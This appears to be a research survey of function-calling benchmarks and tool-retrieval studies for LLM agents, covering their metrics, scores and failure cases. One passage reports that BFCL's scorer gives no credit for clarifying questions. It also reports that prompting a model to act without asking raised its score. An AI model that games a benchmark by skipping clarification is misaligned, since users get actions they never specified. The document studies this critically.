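The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), maintained by the team behind Gorilla, began with syntax-tree tests and has since moved a long way towards whole tasks. It was public by March 2024, when Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the team's own model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that one advantage of the syntax-tree method is that it scales easily to thousands of functions.

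Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* lists four versions, and V4 is still the latest. Each version added new kinds of task, and V4's overall score combines old and new ones with the weights that EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark, sets out:

| Version | Released | Main addition | Weight in V4's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | early 2024 | single-turn tasks written by experts | 10% |
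| V2 | August 2024 | single-turn tasks contributed by users | 10% |
| V3 | September 2024 | conversations of several turns | 30% |
| V4 | July 2025 | web search and memory | 40% |

The last 10% is for requests that none of the available functions can handle, where the model should make no call.

The single-turn tasks offer one function or several, and require one call or several at once. BFCL tests a great many functions, but *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* notes that it often gives the model only a few to choose from. Single-turn tasks made up 3,951 of V3's 4,951 test cases according to *LoopTool* (2025), so the V4 weights changed the benchmark more than the number of new tasks suggests. A model that handled single calls and declined unsuitable requests perfectly, but failed everything else, would score 30% under V4.

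V3 added simulated environments with records that the model can change, such as files, bookings and share orders. After each turn, the scorer checks that these records match the state the reference calls would produce, and that the model has obtained the information those calls returned. The model has to pass both checks on every turn. This is close to the final-state check in τ-bench, but it runs after each turn instead of only at the end. It would catch the mistaken kettle refund if the reference calls refund the lamp.

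V4 moved closer to the work of real agents. In the web-search part, a model must send queries, read the results and put together an answer. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, got 57% of these tasks right when the search results came with short excerpts and 36% when they didn't. The memory part fills a store with information and then tests whether the model can use it. The same model scored 14.2% with a store of labelled entries and 15.5% with one searched by similarity of meaning, but 47.1% with a running summary. V4 also tests how sensitive models are to changes in format, but the overall score doesn't include this test.

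The web-search tasks use a live search service, so two runs a month apart might get different pages. This makes the tasks more realistic than V1's but harder to repeat.

### When the right move is to ask

Of the 800 multi-turn conversations in V4, 400 contain a turn where the model should ask for something. In 200 of them, the user leaves out a necessary value, and in the other 200, a necessary function is missing from the list of tools. In the lamp shop, the customer might write "please cancel one of the items in my order" and explain only in her next message that she means the lamp. Under BFCL's task definition, the model should respond to the first message with a question, or at least without calling a tool.

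Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, found that the scorer skips this turn. A model gets no credit for asking, and guessing can count against it only later, through the changes the guess leaves in the records. Asking again on the next turn is worse than guessing. The user's lines are scripted, so the model gets no reply, and the whole conversation fails because the scorer requires a call on that turn.

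Every incomplete request in BFCL has a complete version. To measure how well models decide whether to act, Liu and Han selected 223 of these pairs in which the right response to the complete request changes the environment, for example by placing an order. They averaged how often a model attempted such a change when the request was complete and how often it held back when something was missing, so a model that always acts or never acts scores 50%.

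OpenAI's gpt-5.4 made the right decision about when to ask 80.7% of the time, the best of seven models, but its official score on the same incomplete items was 32.7%, which put it sixth. Its lead was small, since the top six models all made the right decision between 75.8% and 80.7% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. Their official scores ranged from 32.7% to 58.7%, and differences in knowing when to ask can't explain much of that range.

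Liu and Han then added one line to gpt-5.4's input, telling it to act directly and not to ask. In conversations with a missing value, the model attempted a change on 22.8% of the incomplete turns, up from 11.4%. Its official score in that category rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Its accuracy at deciding when to act barely changed, because it also acted more often on complete requests. A developer who adjusted a model for BFCL might therefore make it less inclined to ask customers what they want, and its leaderboard score would improve.

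Comparing records also has problems. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 200 BFCL V4 tasks attempted by the model MiniMax-M2.7 and disagreed with the official verdict on 40. Of 50 multi-turn tasks examined more closely, 25 had failed, 20 of them because the records didn't match. Some of those 20 were real failures, such as a missing action, but in others the records differed only in punctuation or in details irrelevant to the request.

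### Tasks of a few steps

ACEBench, published in 2025, has a mixture of tasks similar to BFCL's. It has 2,000 entries in English and Chinese, according to *FAMA* (2026). In the Normal part, the grader compares single calls with recorded answers through syntax trees. The Special part contains incomplete or otherwise faulty requests. Only 50 entries (2.5%) are agent tasks, in which the grader checks the simulated environment at the end, so results on these tasks have little effect on an average over all entries.

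HammerBench, from late 2024, imitates conversations with a mobile phone assistant. The users in these conversations leave out details, change their minds or refer back to something they mentioned earlier. The benchmark divides each conversation into snapshots and scores the function call at each one, which shows where in the conversation a model starts to make mistakes.

Most tasks in these suites are short. In the Toolathlon comparison, Li and colleagues report that Claude-4-Sonnet averaged 1.7 turns on ACEBench and 3.8 on the multi-turn part of BFCL. Among the older suites, an APIBench question takes one call, API-Bank's test dialogues average 2.4 calls, and ToolBench solutions average four steps. Calls, steps and turns aren't quite the same thing, but these averages are all well below the ten steps that Wei and colleagues require of a long task.

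The lamp task takes five calls, which is longer than the average task in any of these suites. If a suite tested the five steps separately, each question would have to include the order number and the card, so the model would never need to find them.

### What a narrow test is good for

These suites help developers diagnose failures. When an agent fails to refund a lamp, it may have chosen the wrong function, or chosen the right one and passed it the wrong arguments. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) argues that scoring selection separately distinguishes these errors. If an agent often calls `issue_store_credit` when it should call `refund`, a developer could rewrite the two descriptions and rerun the selection test within minutes, without a simulated customer or a database. The survey also points out that selection accuracy can be a proxy for task completion when the tools can't be run, which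 is normal for anyone with thousands of descriptions and no access to the services behind them.

The tests are also large, which makes small differences easier to detect. MetaTool's selection test has 4,287 queries, so a score of about 70% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, compared with roughly six points for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. A two-point gain on MetaTool's test would probably be real, at least for queries written in the same way.

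Tests are simple to repeat when a program compares a model's calls with recorded answers, because the same call always gets the same score. Researchers can also apply a new score to old outputs. Liu and Han measured the decision to act from stored conversations, without querying the models again or using a language model to score them. ToolBench and the web-search part of BFCL can't be repeated as reliably because they depend on live services.

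Separate scores can also reveal a trade-off that a single success rate would hide. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), one round of extra training raised a small model's score on BFCL's multi-turn part from 21.9% to 26.6%, but lowered its accuracy at recognizing when no function fits from 88.8% to 75.0% on the expert-written requests. Its score on simple Python calls stayed at about 95%. That trade-off might be worthwhile in a shop whose fifteen functions cover nearly everything customers want, but it would be worse for an agent that often receives requests its tools can't handle.

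## How much harder does a task become when more tools are on offer?

Suppose a larger company buys the lamp shop, and the agent's fifteen tools become three hundred, now including tools for payroll, warehouses and advertising. Cancelling the lamp still takes the same five calls, but it may be harder for four reasons. The agent has to read all the descriptions, which takes more time and money. It may attend less to the few descriptions that matter when the input is longer. Some of the new tools may resemble the right one, as `refund_invoice` resembles `refund`. And if the developer shortens the list to the tools that look relevant, the agent may never see one it needs. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 let us roughly separate these effects.

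### What the descriptions cost

The number of tools is a poor guide to how much an agent has to read, because a smaller set can take more tokens to describe. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes 315 tools in about 30,000 tokens, or 95 per tool. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of 58 tools from five common services, which take about 55,000 tokens, or nearly 950 per tool. Slack's eleven tools account for 21,000 of those tokens.

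It also has to read them repeatedly, because the harness sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. A ComplexMCP task took Gemini 3 Flash an average of 11 rounds of tool calls, and so 12 calls to the model. That adds up to about 360,000 tokens of descriptions, while the model itself wrote only 901. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored, a practice known as caching. If the first reading of a prompt of $L$ tokens costs the full price and the other eleven cost a tenth of it, the total is

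$$L + 11 \times 0.1L = 2.1L$$

or the price of about 63,000 new tokens. That is much cheaper than 360,000, but Li and colleagues point out that the repeated text still slows down every step.

### Seven applications and a seed

ComplexMCP tests whether agents can work with a large catalogue of interdependent tools. Seven simulated applications keep records: a messaging app, a shop, a flight-booking service, a share-trading account, a weather service, a news archive, and a small operating system that gives the others a common clock. Together they have more than 150 tools. The catalogue's other tools are utilities that keep no records, such as unit converters.

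Many of the tools work only after another tool has run. Before sending a message, for example, an agent might have to look up the recipient's ID, unblock the contact, speed up the network and ask for extra privileges.

Li and colleagues wrote the 47 tasks by hand, each with a reference trajectory, and never named a tool in a request. The hardest tasks need more than 30 different tools and over 60 calls. A number called the seed determines which people, messages and products exist at the start and which calls will fail. Changing the seed produces a new version of the task, which can be reproduced exactly by using that seed again. A program compares the final records with the correct ones, and the agent succeeds only if it made every required change and no others.

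Sixteen models attempted each task three times with all 315 tools available. Gemini 3 Flash did best, succeeding on 55.3% of tasks, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 44.7% and Claude Opus 4 at 41.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 19.1% and GPT-4o 14.9%. Three people with experience of language-model agents, who typed the same tool calls into a terminal and had one attempt per task, averaged 93.6%. With only 47 tasks, the standard error on Gemini 3 Flash's score is about seven points, so the order of the top few models is unreliable, but the gap between them and people is far too large to be due to chance.

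Li and colleagues tested how much of the difficulty came from the size of the catalogue by varying the number of distractors for four models, from none to the full set. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did markedly worse once they had more than 300 tools to choose from, while the newer Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely held steady.

Most of those two models' failures must therefore have other causes. The agents often assumed that everything started out empty. In one example, the shopping cart already contained a banana, and the agent added what the user wanted and checked out without checking what was already there, so the user paid for the banana too. In another task, Gemini 3 Flash made 69 of 74 required changes across three applications, then booked a flight for the only passenger on file instead of the user. A shorter list of tools would not have prevented either mistake.

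Other agents gave up after a temporary error. GPT-5.1 did this often and averaged 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with 10.2 for Gemini 3 Flash and 10.1 for the human volunteers.

The distractor test was easy in one respect, because about half of the catalogue consists of utilities such as `cosh`, which computes a hyperbolic cosine, and `molar_mass`. An agent trying to book a flight is unlikely to confuse these with the tools it needs.

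### Tools the agent never sees

Li and colleagues also tried showing the model fewer tools. A search program converted the request and every tool description into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are closer together when texts have similar meanings. It then showed the model only the 30 or 60 tools whose vectors were closest to the request's. In another version, the model started with only a search tool and could use it at any point in the task.

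| What the model sees at the start | Prompt length for Gemini 3 Flash, in tokens | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 315 tools | 29,964 | 55.3% | 41.8% |
| the 60 nearest tools | 6,795 | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| the 30 nearest tools | 3,544 | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| a search tool | 334 | 36.9% | 25.5% |

Cutting the list to 30 tools removed nine tenths of the distractors but also reduced the number of successes by about three quarters. A few tasks became impossible because they need more than 30 tools, but the main cause of the drop was probably that the search missed prerequisites.

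One request, for example, was to like the latest post by a contact named Jeremy Guzman. A search for similar descriptions should easily find `like_moment`, the tool for liking posts. But with the seed Li and colleagues used, calling `like_moment` returns a network error. The reference solution calls `acc_network`, which speeds up the network, and then retries `like_moment`. GPT-5.1 reported the error and stopped.

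The request doesn't mention a network, so nothing in it would make `acc_network` rank highly. With a different seed, the first call might have worked and the agent wouldn't have needed the tool. Even a perfect search program couldn't predict the need from the request alone, because it arises only during the task.

An agent that searches as it goes can react to the error by looking for a way to fix the network, which may be why Gemini 3 Flash did so much better that way than with a fixed list of 30 tools. It still did 18 points worse than with the full catalogue. When the network fails, an agent with only a search tool has to guess that something like `acc_network` exists, because it hasn't already read a description it could recall. Li and colleagues also used a small embedding model (the program that produces the vectors), which may explain part of the shortfall.

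### When extra tools help

More tools sometimes improve results. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, assembled 552 working tools from 65 MCP servers, with descriptions that take about 147,000 tokens. They wrote 250 tasks, such as looking up flights or editing files, and tested each model with up to three sizes of catalogue:

| Model | Only the servers the task needs | 32 servers, over 220 tools | All 65 servers, 552 tools |
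|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | not tested |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.8% | 32.2% | not tested |

Qwen3 scored more than eight points higher with the middle-sized catalogue, and GLM-4.5 scored four points higher. Lei and colleagues also count Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that improved, but its gain of a tenth of a point is negligible. With 250 tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points, so only Qwen3's gain is reasonably convincing.

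Extra tools can help by offering another route when the expected one fails. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 passed a text value to a tool that required true or false, and got an authorization error. It gave up when only the needed server was available, but when it made the same mistake with the larger catalogue, it switched to `fetch`, a general tool for downloading data that counts as a distractor in the benchmark's records, and finished the task.

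Both models did poorly with the full catalogue, as the last column shows. The tool descriptions left Claude Sonnet 4 only about 53,000 of its 200,000 input tokens for the task itself, so some attempts may have run out of room. But Qwen3, which could accept a million tokens, still scored almost 22 points lower than it did with the middle-sized catalogue, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

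GPT-5 had the best score of all when it was given only the needed servers (68.1%), but fell to 23.4% with the middle-sized catalogue. The drop probably has more to do with a workaround for a technical limit than with the number of tools. OpenAI's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues put the tool descriptions in the model's written instructions and had it write its calls as ordinary text. When they made Claude Sonnet 4 work the same way with the same catalogue, its score dropped from 62.4% to 15.1%.

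MCPVerse also confirms that hiding tools from a model can lower its success rate. In another test, each model described the servers needed for the task, and a search program using a much stronger embedding model loaded the five closest matches. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 39.8% of tasks and Qwen3 on 39.4%, which were 12 and 14 percentage points lower than with the middle-sized catalogue.

### A catalogue that grows

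Developers usually add tools over time, so they also need to know whether an agent can still do its old work afterwards. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) took existing tasks with automatic checks and released the tools in three to six stages, starting with the most commonly needed. The human-resources tasks, for example, start with 23 tools and end with 66, while the largest catalogue grows to 178. By the last stage, an average of 89% of the available tools are distractors for a given task.

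Agents again did better overall with the full catalogue than with a list of only the needed tools. On simulated office work, the full catalogue raised GPT-5's success rate from 26.0% to 30.2% and its token use from 27.2 million to 75.8 million.

The average hides losses on tasks that the agent could do earlier. To measure them, Ke and colleagues compare each group of tasks at the final stage with the same group at the stage that introduced it:

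$$\text{BWT} = \frac{n_1(b_1 - a_1) + n_2(b_2 - a_2) + \dots + n_k(b_k - a_k)}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_k}$$

BWT stands for backward transfer, and $k$ is the number of stages before the final one. Stage $i$ introduces $n_i$ tasks, on which the agent's success rate is $a_i$ at that stage and $b_i$ at the final stage. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 40 early tasks when they first appear and 18 of the 40 after the catalogue has grown. It also solves 4 of 10 later tasks, both when they first appear and at the final stage. Its BWT is −2/50, or a loss of four percentage points.

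BWT was negative on both sets of tasks, although the model and its instructions stayed the same. The size of the loss is less certain, because Ke and colleagues' summary gives 5.3% as the largest loss from added tools, while a caption near the start of the paper gives 12.1%. The summary's much larger figure of 34.7% is for adding specialist agents that a lead agent can delegate work to, not for adding tools.

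These losses don't contradict the higher overall success rate, because the two comparisons start from different points. An agent given only the tools it needs has no alternatives when a call fails, so adding some tools helps. But some tasks that the agent could do with 25 tools go wrong with 60.

### Distractors that look right

Unlike these experiments, *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) controls how closely the distractors resemble the right tools. It turns worked solutions to mathematics problems into 12,369 small functions. For each of the 7,699 questions, the model sees the functions from the solution together with 5 to 50 distractors. The distractors have five levels of similarity, from functions for another branch of mathematics to functions whose descriptions share keywords with the right ones.

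The number of dependent steps mattered far more than the distractors. In one set of results, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 88% of two-step questions and 60% of six-step questions when given only the tools it needed. With 50 of the most similar distractors added, it scored 88% and 59%. Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors make long problems somewhat harder, and a few of their results fit that conclusion. On five-step questions with five distractors, GPT-4o-mini scored 74% when the distractors came from another branch of mathematics and 65% when they were very similar to the right tools. With 50 distractors, however, it scored 68% with either kind.

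They also took the questions each model had solved with only the right tools and measured how many it could still solve after they added distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share fell from 94% with the least similar distractors to 87% with the most similar. For GPT-4o-mini it stayed at about 90%, and for Llama 3-8B it rose from 66% to 73%. Some of these losses are probably due to variation between runs.

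Extra tools hardly affected the strongest models tested, mostly because those models didn't need tools. GPT-5 scored about 99% in every condition and called a tool on at most about 5% of questions. Claude 4.6's result is more informative because it used tools on about two thirds of questions when the right ones were available. Five distractors lowered its score only from 98.4% to 97.8%.

Calling the wrong function may be easier to recover from in mathematics than in other tasks, because the model can often notice that the answer looks odd and work it out another way. If a shop agent confuses `issue_store_credit` with `refund`, the customer gets the wrong form of repayment, and the agent may never find out.

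### What the developers measured

Anthropic and OpenAI both now let a model search for tools instead of loading every description at the start. Anthropic, which introduced its version in November 2025, reports that search cut the initial input for an agent with more than 50 tools from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, a total that includes the three to five tools the model then found. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and filling in wrong arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. According to *Tool search tool*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude gets significantly worse at choosing tools when it has more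 than 30 to 50 to choose from.

These results seem to contradict ComplexMCP, where Claude Opus 4's performance held steady with over 300 tools but fell sharply when it had to search for them. Several differences could explain this. Anthropic's example tools have descriptions about ten times as long as ComplexMCP's, so 50 of them can take up more context than all 315 of ComplexMCP's. Anthropic also advises developers to keep the three to five most-used tools loaded and to tell the model what kinds of tools it can search for. ComplexMCP's searching agent had neither aid. The test tasks may also differ, but Anthropic hasn't described its own in enough detail to show how many depend on hidden prerequisites.

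OpenAI's feature gives the model more information at the start. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* (March 2026), the model begins with a short list of the available tools and looks up a full definition when it needs one. On 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with all 36 servers connected, this cut total token use by 47% with no change in accuracy. The saving looks smaller than Anthropic's because it is measured over whole tasks, including tool outputs, while Anthropic's figure covers only the input before the model starts the task. OpenAI's *Tool search* explains that newly found definitions go at the end of the input, so the earlier part can stay in the cache.

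Both companies were measuring features that they sell. But OpenAI's result makes sense given the findings of ComplexMCP. If an agent can see that a tool for speeding up the network exists, it doesn't have to guess what to search for.

### Number, similarity and hidden dependence

Increasing the number of tools appears, by itself, to lower recent models' scores only slightly, up to about 300 tools with short descriptions. With a catalogue of 552 tools and 147,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 scored 18 and 22 points lower, respectively, than with the middle-sized catalogue, though some of that drop may come from the length of the descriptions rather than the number of tools.

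The evidence on tool similarity is weaker. In ToolMATH, similarity lowered scores by a few points at most, mainly for small models. Anthropic mentions similar names but gives no measurement. None of these studies varied similarity on tasks where a wrong choice changes a customer's records.

The largest losses occurred when models had to search for tools instead of seeing the full catalogue. Gemini 3 Flash lost between 18 and 42 points in ComplexMCP under this condition, and Claude Opus 4 lost between 16 and 31. An unknown part of this loss is due to the quality of the search program. These figures come from different benchmarks and can't be added together, but they suggest that a large catalogue often lowers scores indirectly, because developers have to hide most of it from the model.

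Newer models have superseded every OpenAI, Anthropic and Google model in these tests, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5. Offering many tools probably harms performance even less now, since the effect had already shrunk between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. A better model may also search better, but it can't use a tool that a fixed list leaves out. A developer with 300 short tool descriptions would therefore probably do best to show the model all of them. A developer with 147,000 tokens of descriptions may have to use search, but should at least show the model the tools' names.

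## Do tool-retrieval scores predict whether an agent finishes its task?

A developer who can't show a model the whole tool catalogue needs a search program to select tools from it, and wants to know how well that program works before building an agent around it. Researchers usually measure this with scores from web search research, which compare the tools a search returns with the tools a task needs. These scores can be calculated without running an agent.

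### Recall, ranking and complete sets

Recall at k is the share of the needed tools that appear in the first k results. The lamp task needs five tools, so a search that returns four of them in its first ten results has a recall at 10 of 80%.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes account of the order, giving more credit for needed tools near the top:

$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the ideal list}}$$

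Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the task needs the tool in place $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the ideal list puts all the needed tools first. A needed tool is worth 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. If four of the lamp tools fill the first four places and the fifth is missing, the sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 + 0.43 = 2.56. The ideal list scores 2.95, so the nDCG is 2.56/2.95, or 0.87.

That looks like a good result. But if the missing tool is `get_order`, the agent can't find out the lamp's item number or the customer's card, and the task is impossible. Another search might find all five tools but put them in places six to ten:

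| Search result | Recall at 10 | nDCG at 10 | Can the agent finish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| four tools in places 1 to 4, `get_order` missing | 80% | 0.87 | no |
| all five tools in places 6 to 10 | 100% | 0.54 | yes |

The order of results matters to a person who reads down the page and stops at the first good one. An agent gets all ten descriptions at once, so a bad order hurts it much less than a missing tool. A more relevant score for agents is completeness at k, which is 1 if every needed tool is in the top k and 0 otherwise.

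A search's average recall can be much higher than its completeness. Suppose a task needs six tools and the search finds each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Recall averages 90%, but the chance of finding all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Real misses aren't independent, so completeness at 90% recall could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. It would be 40% if every incomplete set lacked just one tool, and 90% if the search always found either all six tools or none.

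### Replacing hand-picked tools with retrieved ones

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested retrieval models on a much larger catalogue than most agents face. Their benchmark, ToolRet, merges more than 30 existing datasets, including ToolBench and API-Bank, into 7,615 search tasks and 43,215 tools. On tasks that need web APIs, NV-Embed-v1, a strong embedding model, scored 39% on recall at 10 and 23% on completeness. Requests share few words with the descriptions of the right tools, which makes them harder to match than ordinary search queries.

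Some of these misses may not be real errors, because after the merger a tool from one dataset may be able to handle a request from another but still counts as wrong. When Shi and colleagues restricted each search to the tools in the request's own dataset, NV-Embed-v1's average completeness rose from 32% to 64%. But a smaller catalogue is also easier to search, so we can't tell from this comparison how many of the misses involved usable tools.

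ToolRet has a second set of scores that are probably too high, because they depend on help that an agent at work wouldn't have. GPT-4o saw the correct tools for each request and then wrote an extra instruction, such as one to look for tools that turn audio into text. With these instructions, average completeness rose from 32% to 43%.

To find out how much retrieval matters to an agent, Shi and colleagues took ToolBench tasks and replaced the few tools that the benchmark supplies with tools retrieved from the whole catalogue. They used several embedding models, before and after training them on about 200,000 examples of tool search. These are the results for GPT-3.5 with a model called bge-large:

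| ToolBench queries | Pass rate with supplied tools | Before training: nDCG, pass rate | After training: nDCG, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| one service | 62.0% | 0.34, 50.6% | 0.71, 59.5% |
| several services from one category | 57.2% | 0.09, 49.0% | 0.18, 58.4% |
| several services from one collection | 67.4% | 0.30, 56.9% | 0.68, 59.2% |

Retrieval mattered, since the pass rate fell by 8 to 11 points when the untrained model chose the tools. A better search recovered most of the loss on single-service queries. The other agent, ToolLlama, also did worse with retrieved tools.

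But nDCG was a poor predictor of the size of these changes. In the last row, nDCG more than doubled while the pass rate rose by 2.3 points, which is well within the margin of error if the test used ToolRet's 100 queries of this kind. In the middle row, the pass rate was slightly higher than with the supplied tools, even though nDCG was only 0.18. The other three trained models also beat the supplied tools on those queries, by 2 to 5 points.

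As in ToolBench's original retrieval test, the searches may have found good substitutes for the supplied tools, or the language model may have graded the attempts too generously. GPT-3.5 and ToolLlama are both from 2023, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about current agents. The search also ran only once, before the agent started work, so the agent could not look for a missing tool later.

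### Searching at every step

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent search for tools at any turn, up to a limit of 100 turns. Instead of searching, the agent can call a tool it has already found or give its final answer. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and a program checks each answer against a constructed database. The ten models tested took about 25 turns on average. The shortest solutions need only five to nine tool calls, so most of the turns were searches or calls that the shortest solution didn't need.

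In the standard version of the test, an agent searches among 1,110 tools, of which only 185 work. The rest are unreliable imitations, five for each working tool. Each imitation's description identifies its flaw, such as out-of-date data. A harder version adds three more replacements for each working tool.

Every tool turns information the agent has into one new piece of information. In one task, the finance team has the number of a delivery attempt and wants the payment method for the same purchase. One route takes seven calls:

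delivery attempt → shipment → order → return request → return audit → refund → authorization → payment method

The request doesn't mention a return or a refund, so a single search based on its wording would probably miss the middle steps of this route. An agent can find them by checking what it could look up with an order number, or by identifying which tools return a payment method and working backwards.

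The search program makes finding a working tool easier than it would be in practice, because it returns up to 30 tools and lists every working tool that matches the search before any imitation. Liu and colleagues checked the program with one-step tasks, on which the small model Qwen3-8B found the right tool 92% of the time and answered 86% correctly. It solved none of the full tasks, though it would have solved between a quarter and a half of them if it had completed each step as reliably as it did the one-step tasks.

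| Model | Tasks solved | Kinds of information discovered | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 27.4 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | 25.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | 25.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | 20.7 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.0% | 19.2 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.1% | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8% | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9% | 12.0 | 35.7 |
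| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 9.9 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7.6 | 25.7 |

The margin of error on the four highest scores is about five points either way.

Some failures are partly due to the benchmark's own rules. In the payment-method task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash looked up the customer's default payment method, `pm_9001`, and gave that as its answer. The value was correct, but the grader rejected it because the agent hadn't established that this was the method used for the purchase. That's reasonable, since a customer's default card may not be the one she paid with. GPT-5.4's failure in a similar task is harder to defend. It found `pm_9001` in the same way and passed it to a tool that looks up payment types. The environment refused the call because of where the identifier had come from, although a real payment service would have accepted it. After several such refusals, the run ended.

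### Finding tools and choosing among them

The third column of the table counts the kinds of information, beyond those in the request, that the agent's searches and calls made available. Across the ten models, this count correlates strongly with the share of tasks solved (r = 0.90). On its own, the correlation suggests that agents fail because they don't discover enough tools.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of it reflects the difference between weak and strong models, which probably differ in many other ways, because five of the ten models solved almost nothing. Success also increases discovery, because each useful call gives the agent new information to search with. And Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 all discovered between 18 and 21 kinds of information, but solved 3%, 19% and 52% of tasks.

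Liu and colleagues also examined unproductive calls in failed runs, meaning calls that returned nothing new that was needed for any valid route. Before 78% of these calls, the agent had already retrieved at least one tool that would have advanced the task. It usually called a tool from its latest searches instead. In 45% of the cases where a useful tool was available, that tool came from more than two searches earlier. Forgetting can't fully explain this, because a useful tool often turned up again in later searches and the agent still didn't use it.

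These findings are compatible because the correlation compares whole models, while the 78% describes single moments in failed runs. A tool that helps with the next step isn't enough to finish the task, so the figure doesn't mean that 78% of failed runs had everything they needed. An agent that ignores a useful tool also misses the information that would lead it to other tools, so its search stays narrow and it fails the task. Poor tool choices could therefore explain some of the correlation that seems to come from poor discovery.

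More searching didn't help much by itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash searched about ten times for every tool it called, and 91% of its failed runs ended while it was still searching. GPT-5.4 gave up more often, although it had been told that every task had a solution.

The harder version of the benchmark tests discovery more directly by removing working tools from the search results. Their replacements return an error, return a false value without warning, or do something other than what the agent needs. At least one complete route always remains. With only one route left, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 51.9% to around 30%, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

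So missing tools can do great damage even when a solution still exists. However, the drop also includes the effect of the replacement tools, and silent failures did the most harm. In one run, GPT-5.4 was looking for an account number. The first tool it tried returned an error, and the second returned `aaabbbundefined`, which the agent gave as its final answer. Across the four models examined, agents passed a false value to a later call in 42% of cases, but they never passed on an error message. They almost never called replacements with a different purpose, which suggests that they read the descriptions well enough to reject those tools.

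Liu and colleagues then told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer. Most models gained less than five points, even with up to five reminders. An agent that has relied on a false value has to go back and question it, and extra turns don't guarantee that it will.

### Predicting the next call from past runs

If agents often choose badly among the tools they have found, a shorter and better-chosen list might help. Kher, DK and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, used records of successful runs to make such lists. In the lamp shop, their program would look up which tools past agents had called after `find_customer`, `list_orders` and `get_order`, and show the model the most likely ones. It scores each candidate tool $t$ by

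$$s(t) = \frac{(1-w)\,L(t) + w\,P(t)}{T}$$

$P(t)$ is the logarithm of how often $t$ came next in past runs. $L(t)$ is the logarithm of a score for how similar the present conversation is to past ones in which agents chose $t$. The program learns to set the weight $w$ at each step, along with $T$, which controls how sharply the scores differ. In the main test, $w$ averaged about 0.02, so the ranking depended mostly on similarity to past conversations. If the sequence of calls is new, or no candidate stands out, the program searches by tool descriptions instead.

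The tests covered six environments, three of which are different sizes of a mixture of retail and telecom tasks. For the main comparison, the evaluators replaced each wrong call with the recorded one before the next step, so that mistakes couldn't accumulate. This is how often GPT-5.4 chose the right next tool:

| Environment | All tools | Five tools by description | Five tools by TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
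| Retail and telecom, 46 tools | 63.8% | 26.5% | 69.4% |
| Retail and telecom, 91 tools | 60.2% | 26.1% | 66.1% |
| Retail and telecom, 128 tools | 57.2% | 27.7% | 61.9% |
| Banking, 103 tools | 55.0% | 9.5% | 45.7% |
| API-Bank, 21 tools | 82.4% | 72.7% | 88.3% |
| BFCL V3, 128 tools | 61.6% | 56.4% | 68.4% |

Searching by description did badly in retail, telecom and banking, where it more than halved the model's accuracy. TRACER beat the full catalogue everywhere except in banking, where agents constantly use a few general tools, such as a search of the bank's documents, and the preceding calls don't indicate when they will need one. Adding three general tools to every list raised GPT-5.4's banking accuracy to 51.6%, still below its accuracy with the full catalogue.

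Kher and colleagues count 21 wins over the full catalogue in 24 combinations of model and environment, but for each combination they use the better of two versions, one with extra general tools and one without. The version without those tools won 19 comparisons, lost all four in banking, and lost one other by only 0.3 points.

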